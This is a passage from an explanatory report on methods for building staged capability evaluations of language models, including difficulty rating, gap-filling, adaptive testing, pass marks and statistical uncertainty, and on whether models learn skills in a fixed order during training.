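The chance of success rises with the combined margin along the usual S-shaped curve. The parameter τ (tau) determines how much the weakest ability matters. When τ is close to 0, the formula gives a plain average, so a strength can make up for a weakness. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin counts. Suppose a system has margins of 2, 2 and −1 on an item, and a combined margin of 0 means a 50% chance of success. Plain averaging then gives a 73% chance, using only the smallest margin gives 27%, and τ = 1 gives 50%.

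Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after simulating 20 systems with known abilities and checking how well the method recovered those abilities. For the ability it recovered worst, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.76 with τ = 1 and 0.61 with plain averaging. But the same formula had generated the simulated answers, so the simulation doesn't show that real models combine abilities this way, as they acknowledge.

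The formula also implies that adding a requirement can make an item easier, which is implausible. If an item has a single demand and the margin is −1, the chance of success is 27%. Adding a second demand that the system meets easily, with a margin of 2, raises the chance to 41%. The formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, but it doesn't capture how demands add up.

It also makes ADeLe less independent of other models. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate baseline chance of success for each simulated system, they recovered the shape of its profile but not its overall level (a correlation of 0.12 with the truth). Using one baseline for all the systems raised the correlation to 0.98, but made each system's scores depend partly on the other systems in the fit.

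To match systems to jobs, the researchers asked 410 employees to pick their five most important work activities and, for each one, divide 100 points among the abilities it needs. They used the points to weight the profiles of six AI systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, came first on all 18 activities. But the points measure how much an ability matters, not what level of it the work demands, so the scores can rank systems for a task but can't show that any of them is good enough to do it.

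### A model as the rater

Using a language model to rate items that language models will answer seems circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies a rubric that people wrote. They also averaged ratings from two companies' models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, which reduces the effect of either model's quirks but not of errors that both make.

In ADeLe, GPT-4o rated the demand levels and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its role as rater may not explain why its results on familiar tasks were the easiest to predict from those levels, because they were also the easiest to predict with both baselines, which don't use its ratings.

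*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Ten models rated 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with the best prompt for each model, the ratings had rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.37 with official difficulties estimated from students' answers. All ten models rated the questions as too easy, typically by about one point and by about three for o3. Adding a constant to the ratings corrects this error but doesn't improve the ranking.

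This result may not apply directly to ADeLe. Brant and colleagues asked for one overall rating instead of levels on separate rubrics, and ADeLe's levels describe what an item requires, not how many Brazilian students will get it right. For the 38% of questions that had pictures, the models saw text descriptions instead. The questions were also similar in difficulty, which makes items hard to rank. Always guessing the average would have given a typical error of only 1.2 points, smaller than any model's.

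Still, GPT-4o's best correlation was 0.32, with a prompt that told it to consider reading complexity, background knowledge, reasoning steps and the quality of the wrong options. That is fairly close to what a rubric does. Its ratings of a typical question also had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across eight prompts. A designer who uses a model as a rater should therefore fix the prompt in advance, and use the ratings to sort items into broad stages but not to order items within a stage.

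### Converting difficulty into human time

A demand level or a difficulty estimate means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) converts difficulty into the time a skilled person would need to complete the task. The method does look at who passes, since it starts by fitting the two-parameter model to many language models' results on several benchmarks. One of these benchmarks is a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which the research organisation METR had published human completion times.

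On those tasks, the estimated difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people took, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a five-minute task should take a person nearly an hour (5 × 2.26³ ≈ 58 minutes). Liu and colleagues can use this relationship to estimate human times for other benchmarks from model results alone.

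On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges with recorded times for the first human solution, BRIDGE's estimate was between half and double the recorded time for 92% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that people sorted into four time ranges, BRIDGE placed tasks in the right range more reliably than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 did from reading the descriptions.

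The conversion assumes that human time relates to difficulty for models in the same way in every field, which can't always be true. Copying out a thousand phone numbers would take a person hours but is easy for a model, so BRIDGE would greatly underestimate the human time. The method also can't handle items that no model solves, and Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of the Cybench check. BRIDGE therefore can't replace a rubric for a new top stage that no model can pass yet.

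### Anchoring levels to the world's population

Another way to give levels a human meaning is to define them by how many people could succeed. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try this with ADeLe's rubrics. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer an item correctly, then:

level = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that 10% of people would get right is at level 1, an item that 1% would get right is at level 2, and so on. ADeLe originally assumed roughly this spacing for every ability.

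Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues instead took results from existing tests, including the PISA and TIMSS school assessments and ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests. They gave language models each item, its success rate and a description of the people who took it, then asked the models to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed.

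To check such estimates, they had the models predict the success rate of everyone who took a test from the rate of one subgroup, such as younger people. On ICAR, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the order of the items less accurate. This is a bad sign for the much larger step from test takers to the whole world, where there are no true rates to compare with.

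The method therefore depends on language models accurately predicting how people of every age and country would do on a test. Romero and colleagues warn that these models have Western biases and that the errors grow with cultural distance. The definition also mixes the demands of an item with access to schooling. If more people studied chemistry, a chemistry question would move down the scale even though its demands hadn't changed.

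Their estimates still cast doubt on comparisons between ADeLe's abilities. They fitted a separate base for each group of rubrics and got about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume. Moving from level 1 to level 4 would make success about 130 times rarer for knowledge and about 33,000 times rarer for volume, so a model that scores 4 on both isn't equally far ahead of most people in each. For comprehension the base was close to 1. Items at higher levels were hardly any harder for people, so even the order of those levels is in doubt.

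## How should questions be spread over stages, and when is a stage passed?

Once every item has a difficulty, a designer can see where on the scale a test has many items and where it has hardly any. Sun and colleagues treat a benchmark as a distribution of equally weighted items over difficulty. This distribution can determine which of two models scores higher.

Suppose model E gets 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones right, while model F gets 90% and 45%. On a benchmark with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, E scores higher, by 82% to 81%. With 50 of each, F scores higher, by 67.5% to 62.5%. Either mix can be reasonable, but the designer should choose the mix deliberately because it can change which model ranks first.

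### Mismatch and gaps

Sun and colleagues measure two possible faults in a distribution. For both, they rescale the difficulties so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1.

The mismatch distance is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the distribution the designer intended. Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread if the designer has no reason to favour any part of the scale. They prove that only an even target spread guarantees that one model's measured lead over another is at least its average lead over the whole scale, wherever on the scale that lead arises.

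Sun and colleagues measure the largest coverage gap, the longest stretch of the scale without any items. In a test of five items with difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the largest gap is 0.7, between the last two items. An even spread would put the items at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so they would have to move by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The mismatch distance is the average of these moves, 0.22.

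The mismatch distance limits how misleading a comparison can be. If one model's lead over another changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead on the intended distribution by at most L times the mismatch distance. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.16, the two leads differ by at most 8 percentage points.

Gaps matter most when researchers follow a model through training. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only over a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the test can miss the improvement however often the tester reruns it. In the five-item example, a model could go from 20% to 90% success on items with difficulties between 0.4 and 0.9 without changing its score, because the test has no such items. An improvement over a wider range must include at least one test item, so enough repeated runs will reveal it.

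The theorem allows for improvements that change abruptly with difficulty, such as a big gain at difficulty 0.4 and none at 0.3. But in the one-parameter model that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item, and most on items near the language model's ability level. If real gains are this smooth, a gap makes them harder, but not impossible, to detect.

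### Gaps in existing benchmarks

Sun and colleagues calculated both measures for 25 benchmarks, with an even spread as the target. Ten had a mismatch distance of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. These six show the range:

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch distance | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
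| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |

A large benchmark can still be lopsided, as ScienceQA is, or have large gaps. If HumanEval's 164 items were evenly spread, the gaps would be only about 0.006, but the largest is 0.165. In AIME 2024, which developers often use to follow training, the five largest gaps together cover half the scale.

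The exact gap sizes are uncertain because each depends on the estimated difficulties of just two neighbouring items. Absolute gap sizes also aren't comparable between benchmarks, because each scale runs from that benchmark's easiest item to its hardest, and a single extremely hard item can create a large gap below it.

### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill to fill a gap by creating items with a target difficulty in the middle of it. A language model rewrites existing items of similar difficulty, and a second model checks the answers. The models used for the original difficulty estimate then attempt each new item, which places it on the same scale. The new items closest to that target are rewritten in the next round, for up to eight rounds, and human experts check the final choice.

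Small changes can bring a problem close to its target difficulty. One problem is to find how many white rooks fit on an 8 × 8 chessboard with six black rooks if each rook may attack only rooks of the other colour. Changing this to a 9 × 9 board with seven black rooks moved the difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886, against a target of 0.885.

Across eight benchmarks, adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, while rewriting randomly chosen items, with the same number of attempts, reduced it by 18%.

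To test whether this makes progress easier to detect, Sun and colleagues trained three models further so that each improved around a gap in one year's AIME. They ran every item 32 times before and after the extra training. On the original 30 items, none of the gains was statistically significant, and the gain on AIME 2024 was only one extra correct answer in 960. With one BenchFill item added, all three gains were significant.

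However, nearly all of the measured gain came from the added items. Judging from the averages, success on them rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points in the three cases, the last going from no correct runs to 32 out of 32. A single item is weak evidence of progress over a range of difficulty, since the model may have learned to solve only that kind of problem. Several different items in the same gap would make a stronger test.

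Designers can also remove items from crowded parts of the scale. Sun and colleagues did this for eight mathematics benchmarks and compared each one's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Removing the same number of items at random made almost no difference. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math.

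The stages should cover adjacent ranges of difficulty. To keep their average difficulties far apart, the designer should make each stage wide instead of leaving gaps between narrow ones. If stage two covers difficulties from 0 to 3 and stage three covers 3 to 6, with items spread evenly within each, their averages are three units apart and there is no large gap between the stages. Separate scores for each stage also make mismatch less of a problem, because readers can weight the stages to suit their own purpose.

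### Adaptive testing

A test that covers the whole scale gives every model many items that are far too easy or too hard for it. Adaptive testing avoids this by using the model's answers so far to choose the next item. Some exams for people work this way, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applies the idea to checkpoints.

The method, Fluid Benchmarking, starts with a difficulty and a discrimination for each item, estimated in advance from other models' results using item response theory. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability. It then picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would sharpen the estimate:

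information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of a right answer. An item with a discrimination of 1 gives the most information, 0.25, when P is 50%. If the item is three units too hard, P is about 5% and the information is only 0.045, so one well-matched item gives more information than five of these. Doubling the discrimination of a well-matched item quadruples its information. The test usually gives a harder item after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.

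The researchers tried this on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models, using six benchmarks. They compared it with the usual shortcut of calculating accuracy on a random subset of items:

| Items per benchmark | Rank error, random | Rank error, Fluid | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

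Rank error is how many places off the method was when it predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is the total movement of the score from checkpoint to checkpoint, divided by the score's overall change during training. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking did better on both measures than a random subset with fifty times as many items.

Choosing items adaptively mainly reduces the fluctuation. With random subsets of 100 items, estimating ability instead of accuracy reduced the rank error from 16.9 to 10.6, but the fluctuation only fell from 19.8 to 17.8. Adaptive selection also avoids faulty items, since these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

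An adaptive test can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so halving the error takes four times as much information. During one model's training run, each test stopped when the standard error fell below the typical difference between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

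### How much does adaptive testing save?

Adaptive testing saves far more items compared with a full benchmark than compared with a random subset. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimated accuracy on HellaSwag, a set of about 5,600 items about how everyday situations continue. Using 41 adaptively chosen items, less than 1% of the benchmark, gave an average error of 2.0 percentage points, but 100 random items gave an error of only 2.4 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, 48 adaptive items did slightly worse than 100 random ones. Compared with random selection, adaptive testing therefore saved about half of the items, which is still useful.

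Results also vary between benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six tests of model safety. On one with 5,694 items, six adaptive items gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On another, random subsets reached a correlation of 0.9 with about 556 items, while Fluid Benchmarking hadn't reached it with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the method for expensive tests that many models will take, because estimating the item values requires collecting results first.

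*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, points out other drawbacks. The choice of each item depends on the previous answer, so the tester can't run all the items at once. Different models also answer different items, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce. If two models are close in ability, a test that stops once it can separate them may need almost the full benchmark.

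In a staged evaluation, adaptive testing also means that a strong model may never attempt an item from stage one. Its ability estimate predicts that it would pass that stage, but the prediction goes untested. Adaptive testing is therefore good for locating a model on the scale but poor for finding out whether models that pass later stages also pass the earlier ones.

### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark for a stage should depend on how the result will be used. A researcher who wants to know when a skill begins to appear might choose 50%, while a company that wants a model to process invoices without checking its work needs a mark close to 100%. Some studies of training use a relative mark, such as half of the model's final score.

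The designer then has to allow for guessing. If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, the usual correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

On items with four options, chance is 25%, so a score of 70% corrected for guessing becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%. A model that can solve 60% of the items and picks at random on the other 40% gets a quarter of those right, which adds 10 points. On yes/no items, the same 70% becomes 40%.

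Without this correction, the same mark requires different levels of knowledge in different stages. If stage two has four-option items and stage three has open answers, an 80% mark requires a model to know 73% of the answers in stage two but 80% in stage three. To require 80% in both, the designer should set the mark for stage two at 85%.

The correction assumes that all wrong options are equally plausible and that the model doesn't favour any particular answer. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, so its corrected score will be too high. The answers also still need to be balanced, because if "Yes" is right for 16 of 20 items, a model that always answers "Yes" scores 60% even after correction.

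### How certain is a pass?

The items in a stage are a sample of those the designer could have written at that level, so a model's score on them may be higher or lower than its true success rate, the share it would get right over all such items. If a model gets 16 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The interval narrows to 71% to 87% with 80 of 100 right, and to 76% to 84% with 320 of 400.

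These figures come from the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this formula, or a Bayesian equivalent, for small tests. The more common method, adding and subtracting about two standard errors, fails badly when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 of 20 right, that method gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval starts at 84%. Bootstrapping, which resamples the results by computer, isn't a safe alternative. In tests reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the bootstrap interval contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 items, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval.

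The uncertainty matters most for models near the pass mark. This table shows the chance of scoring at least 80%:

| True success rate | Chance of passing, 20 items | Chance of passing, 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | under 1% |
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99% |

With 20 items, a model with a true rate of 70% passes almost a quarter of the time. Adding items lowers that chance, but a model whose true rate is exactly at the pass mark passes roughly half the time however many items the stage has.

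If a false pass would have serious consequences, the designer can require the whole interval to lie above 80%. This takes a perfect score on 20 items, or at least 88 correct answers on 100. A less strict option is to report each result as "passed", "failed" or "uncertain" and give the uncertain models more items. If the items share a text or a trick, these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

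### One success or reliable success?

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose model H has a 50% chance on every item, while model J always solves half the items and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but four runs of each item separate them:

| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | 50% | 50% |
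| Items solved at least once in four runs | 94% | 50% |
| Items solved in all four runs | 6% | 50% |

The best measure depends on how people will use the model. One success in four tries is valuable if a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program. If nobody will check the answers, reliable success matters more. A stage that counts one success in several tries as a pass should avoid multiple-choice items, because a model that guesses among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

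Running each item more times doesn't make up for having too few items. Running 20 items 32 times each gives a precise success rate for those items, but little information about how the model would do on others at the same level. Spreading the same 640 answers over 160 items, with four runs each, will usually give a better estimate for the stage. The number of runs can also vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a method that monitors a test as it runs and stops collecting answers when there are enough for a reliable conclusion about an item or a group of items. Unlike adaptive testing, it doesn't need difficulty estimates in advance.

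### Starting late and stopping early

Psychologists often give children tests whose items run from easiest to hardest. The tester starts an older child partway through the list. If the child gets the first few items right, the tester credits all the earlier ones without asking them. If not, the tester goes back to easier items. After a set number of failures in a row, such as three, the tester stops and counts the remaining items as failed. These rules save time and spare children a long series of questions they can't answer.

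A language model doesn't get tired or discouraged, so the only benefit of such rules is a cheaper test. The risk is greater than with children, because models' results are often uneven. Consider an invented model that takes six stages of 20 items with a pass mark of 16:

| Stage | Correct of 20 | Stop after one failed stage | Stop after two failed stages in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | Pass | Pass |
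| 2 | 18 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 11 | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | 9 | Not run | Fail |
| 5 | 17 | Not run | Not run |
| 6 | 5 | Not run | Not run |

Perhaps stages three and four test counting letters and following directions, while stage five tests algebra. Both stop rules miss the model's success at stage five. The stricter rule skips 60 of the 120 items and the looser one skips 40, but under either rule the model's ability would appear to run out after stage two.

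A stop rule can also change which of two models looks better. Li and colleagues found two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, although one did better on the harder items and the other on the easier ones. The first had a much higher estimated ability under item response theory (1.2 compared with 0.6), but a rule that stops at the first failure would tend to favour the second.

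Bad luck can trigger a stop too. A model with a true success rate of 90% on every stage has a 96% chance of passing a stage of 20 items, but only an 80% chance of passing five such stages in a row. Stopping rules based on single items are even more vulnerable to bad luck. A model that gets 70% of items right has about a 31% chance of failing three in a row somewhere in a set of 20.

Skipping the early stages has the opposite problem, because it gives a model credit for basic skills that it may lack. A tester can reduce both risks by running a few items, such as five open-answer questions, from every stage that the rules would leave out, and running the full stage if the results are surprising. Above the stopping point, at least two correct answers out of five would count as surprising. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would get at least two right 99% of the time, but a model with a true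 accuracy of 5% would do so only 2% of the time.

Gating means running a stage only if the model passed the one before. It is worth considering when the upper stages are expensive, for example because they contain tasks that take hours of computing or answers that experts have to mark. It is unnecessary for short questions that a computer can mark, since running all six stages costs very little. Before relying on gating, the designer should run every stage on several models of the same kind to check that the order of difficulty holds. In a long training run, the tester can repeat this check by running all the stages on every tenth checkpoint and gating the others. If missing a success would be dangerous, as in a test of whether a model can break into computer systems, the tester should run the hard stages even if the model fails the easy ones.

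## Do language models learn abilities in a fixed order?

Gating and stop rules require only that the stages be ordered by difficulty. Researchers who follow a model through training often make the stronger assumption that it learns the abilities in the same order, so a model that passes stage two will learn the stage-three ability next.

### What a true sequence requires

A high jumper who clears 1.60 metres can also clear 1.40. A set of tasks with this property is a Guttman scale, or cumulative scale, named after the social scientist Louis Guttman. Passing a later task implies passing every earlier one, and a tester can count how often real results break the rule. Here are invented results for four models:

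| | Copy a word | Make a noun plural | Translate a word | Two-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Model B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Model C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Model D | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Models A, B and C fit the scale, but model D fails plurals and passes two later tasks. One way to measure how well the results fit is to count how many would have to change for the whole table to fit. Only model D's result on plurals would have to change, so 15 of the 16 results (94%) fit the scale, which is above the usual standard of 90%.

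That figure is flattering, as a count by pairs of tasks shows. A violation is then any case where a model fails the easier task of a pair and passes the harder one. Model D has two, plurals with translation and plurals with arithmetic. To judge whether two is a small number, the tester compares it with the number that chance would produce. Half the models fail plurals and half pass translation, so if the two tasks had nothing to do with each other, a quarter of the models, or one in this table, would do both. The same calculation gives half a violation each for plurals with arithmetic and translation with arithmetic, and none for pairs with copying, which every model passes. Chance would therefore produce two violations, exactly as many as the table has:

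1 − (observed violations / expected violations) = 1 − 2/2 = 0

A perfect scale scores 1 on this measure. Four models are too few to prove anything, but the example shows why a high percentage of fitting results isn't enough.

To show the order of learning, the rows must be checkpoints of one model rather than different finished models. Researchers usually reduce each task to an emergence point, the first checkpoint at which the model's score passes a chosen threshold. They then use a rank correlation to compare the order of these points between models.

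### The Implicit Curriculum study

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models learn abilities in the same order. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a common order during pretraining, although nobody sets that order, and that they learn a combined skill after its component skills.

The evaluation has 53 simple tasks, such as copying "gTpigTHK", turning "child" into "children", translating "hello" into French and naming a country's capital. It also has 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. For example, the model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING" by changing the word form and then capitalizing every letter. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

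The ten models had between 410 million and 13 billion weights and came from four families whose developers publish checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering at most the first trillion training tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). In the main analysis, a task counted as emerged when a model's accuracy on it first passed 80%.

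Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early in every model. Changing letters to capitals or lower case came next, followed by plurals and other word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and most of the composite tasks came last or not at all. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. A correlation of 0.81 means roughly that two models agree on the order of four in five pairs of tasks. The training data seemed to matter little. Amber, trained mainly on ordinary text, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code, had a correlation of 0.87.

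Part of this agreement is about which tasks the models never learned, because Liu and colleagues tied all of a model's unlearned tasks for last place. Twelve of the composites end by reversing a word, such as translating "hello" into French and reversing it to get "ruojnob", and accuracy on composites with reversal usually stayed at zero. If two models tied those 12 tasks for last and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.34. With 30 shared failures, it would be 0.69. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would better measure whether they learned them in the same order.

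Some of the emergence points are also uncertain, because three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false items each. A model that guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least ten right, but if it guesses afresh at each of 20 checkpoints, it has about a 32% chance of doing so at least once. Requiring a score to hold for three checkpoints in a row mostly removes this problem, and the average correlation with that rule was still 0.79.

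### Do composite skills come after their parts?

The hypothesis also predicts that no composite emerges before its components. Of 76 composite cases, 54 (71%) followed this order. In 19, the composite emerged before one of its components, and in 3 it emerged before both. Ties counted as following the order, and they occur easily with only 20 checkpoints.

All three cases that broke the order for both components involved taking the first letter. The format of the items may explain this. In the simple task, the model gets a sentence ("the cat went up the tree") and must answer "t", while in the composites it gets a single word. The simple task may therefore have been harder than the composites.

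Other composites can be solved without their components. In one, the model has to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the last letter. The answer, "A", is the first letter of the original word, so a model that can't reverse anything can still get it right.

Liu and colleagues also extracted a function vector for each task, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal activity as it begins a correct answer. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. The researchers used the curves of similar tasks to predict the curve of a composite they had left out, and the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the typical error for the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model rose from about 7 percentage points to 21. A composite's learning curve thus resembles those of other composites more than those of its parts,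 which is a reason to test combinations directly.

### Why the threshold matters

The agreement between models depends heavily on the definition of emergence. These are the correlations for nine of the ten models:

| A task emerges when the score reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
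| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

An invented example shows how a relative threshold can reverse an order:

| Accuracy after | 100 billion tokens | 200 billion | 300 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, plurals | 30% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Strong model, translation | 5% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
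| Weak model, plurals | 10% | 35% | 60% | 84% |
| Weak model, translation | 4% | 6% | 5% | 6% |

With a fixed threshold of 50%, both models learn plurals first, and the weak one never learns translation. If the threshold is instead half of each model's best score, the strong model still learns plurals first, but the weak model appears to learn translation 200 billion tokens before plurals. This is because its best translation score is 6%, so a score of 4% counts as having learned it.

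Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation, and some of their results fit it. With the threshold at half the best score, the two smallest Pythia models still correlated at 0.87, while the second smallest correlated at only 0.09 with the much stronger 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 model. But the correlation between the two largest OLMo-2 models, both fairly strong, also fell from 0.87 to 0.56. Relative thresholds may also lower correlations by giving nearly every task an emergence point, which removes the agreement that came from tasks sharing last place.

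A fixed threshold is the better choice for a staged evaluation because a score of 4% is too low to be useful. The threshold has to be well above the score expected from guessing.

### Learning in parallel

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, had already found a systematic order in much smaller models. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on the same 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text, with different random starting values. Every 100 training steps, they tested whether each copy gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, using 96 sets of sentence pairs. All the copies finished above chance on 64 of these sets. The orders in which the copies learned those 64 sets had an average correlation of 0.74.

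Evanson and colleagues then asked whether models begin learning later skills only after acquiring earlier ones. They divided the 64 skills into early, middle and late groups and found that 95% of the skills began to improve within the first 300 steps, whichever group they were in. The skills grew in parallel at different speeds. Skills learned this way can still emerge one after another, so a tester who plots only the emergence points can't distinguish parallel learning from sequential learning.

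The data on children came from speech samples of 54 Hebrew speakers aged between 18 months and nearly six years. An earlier study of these children had proposed three stages: simple sentences, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses ("the boy that I saw"). Evanson and colleagues found one suitable test for each stage, and 46 of the 48 models learned the three stages in the children's order, compared with about eight expected if the order were random.

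This match is weaker than it looks because the tests measured whether a verb agrees with its subject, which a model can often get right by matching the verb to the nearest noun. That shortcut fails in "The boys that the teacher knows are late", where the nearest noun is "teacher". The 48 models never rose above chance on such sentences at the relative-clause stage, so they had apparently learned the shortcut instead of the grammar. A larger GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text got more than 75% of them right. The children also had to produce a structure in their own speech, while the models only had to score one sentence above another.

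The order in which the models learned all 64 skills fits linguistic theory less well. Agreement in simple sentences was among the last, and a type of long-distance question was among the first. This may be because Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned at 90% of its final accuracy, a level that a skill ending just above chance can reach through noise.

### Frequency or complexity?

Simple sentences are easier to build than nested ones and more common in text, and either fact could explain why models learn them first. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found the same order in repeated training runs: which verbs take an object (within 100 steps), then finer classes of verb, then relative clauses (after 1,000 steps). The mix of text stays the same throughout pretraining, so a change in the data can't explain the order. The study doesn't establish whether frequency or complexity does.

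If models learn relative clauses late because they're rare in the training text, a developer could get a model to learn them earlier by adding more of them. The test's stages would then be in the wrong order for that model.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) provides some evidence that the order in which models learn abilities does not depend only on how often each task appears in training. Billa trained small networks from scratch on eight tasks with symbols and numbers, each at three levels of difficulty. Every task and level appeared equally often in training, but the networks learned copying, reversing and sorting early at every size, while they learned long addition, harder multiplication and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after division) late.

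### Does the order change with model size?

Billa's six networks had between 405,000 and 151 million weights. A network acquired a task when its accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row. This table gives the training step at which that happened for the hardest level of three tasks:

| Weights | Sort eight numbers | Add three-digit numbers | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
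| 405,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 16,000 |
| 1.8 million | 1,800 | 10,500 | 9,100 |
| 7.4 million | 1,700 | 6,900 | 8,100 |
| 25 million | 1,500 | 11,500 | 6,200 |
| 85 million | 1,700 | 7,900 | 6,000 |
| 151 million | 1,600 | 13,000 | 5,800 |

The networks always learned sorting first, but the order of addition and modular arithmetic varied. The smallest network learned addition long before modular arithmetic, while the three largest learned addition well after it.

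Network size may not explain the change in order. When Billa repeated the training with other random starting values, the number of steps needed to learn hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600. The gaps between the two tasks are only 1,400 steps at 1.8 million weights and 1,200 at 7.4 million, so their order at those sizes could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, the smallest network took 19,500 steps to learn addition, which would put addition after modular arithmetic at that size too. The three largest networks also trained with a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments at each step. The results therefore support a stable division between easy and hard tasks, but not a fixed order among the hard ones.

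Even the division depends on the threshold. One task that seemed easy was judging whether a string of bits has odd or even parity. A network that always answers "even" gets about half the items right, so it reaches the 50% threshold without learning anything. The comparison task has a similar problem. Most networks appeared to learn to compare two-digit numbers before one-digit numbers, which would be a strange order. Two-digit numbers are rarely equal, so a network that always answers "less" scores about 49% on them, compared with 45% on one-digit numbers, and needs less improvement to reach 50%.

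Surprisingly, all six networks learned to multiply one-digit numbers before they learned to add them. Schools teach addition first because multiplication builds on it, but there are only a hundred products of one-digit numbers, so a network can memorise them.

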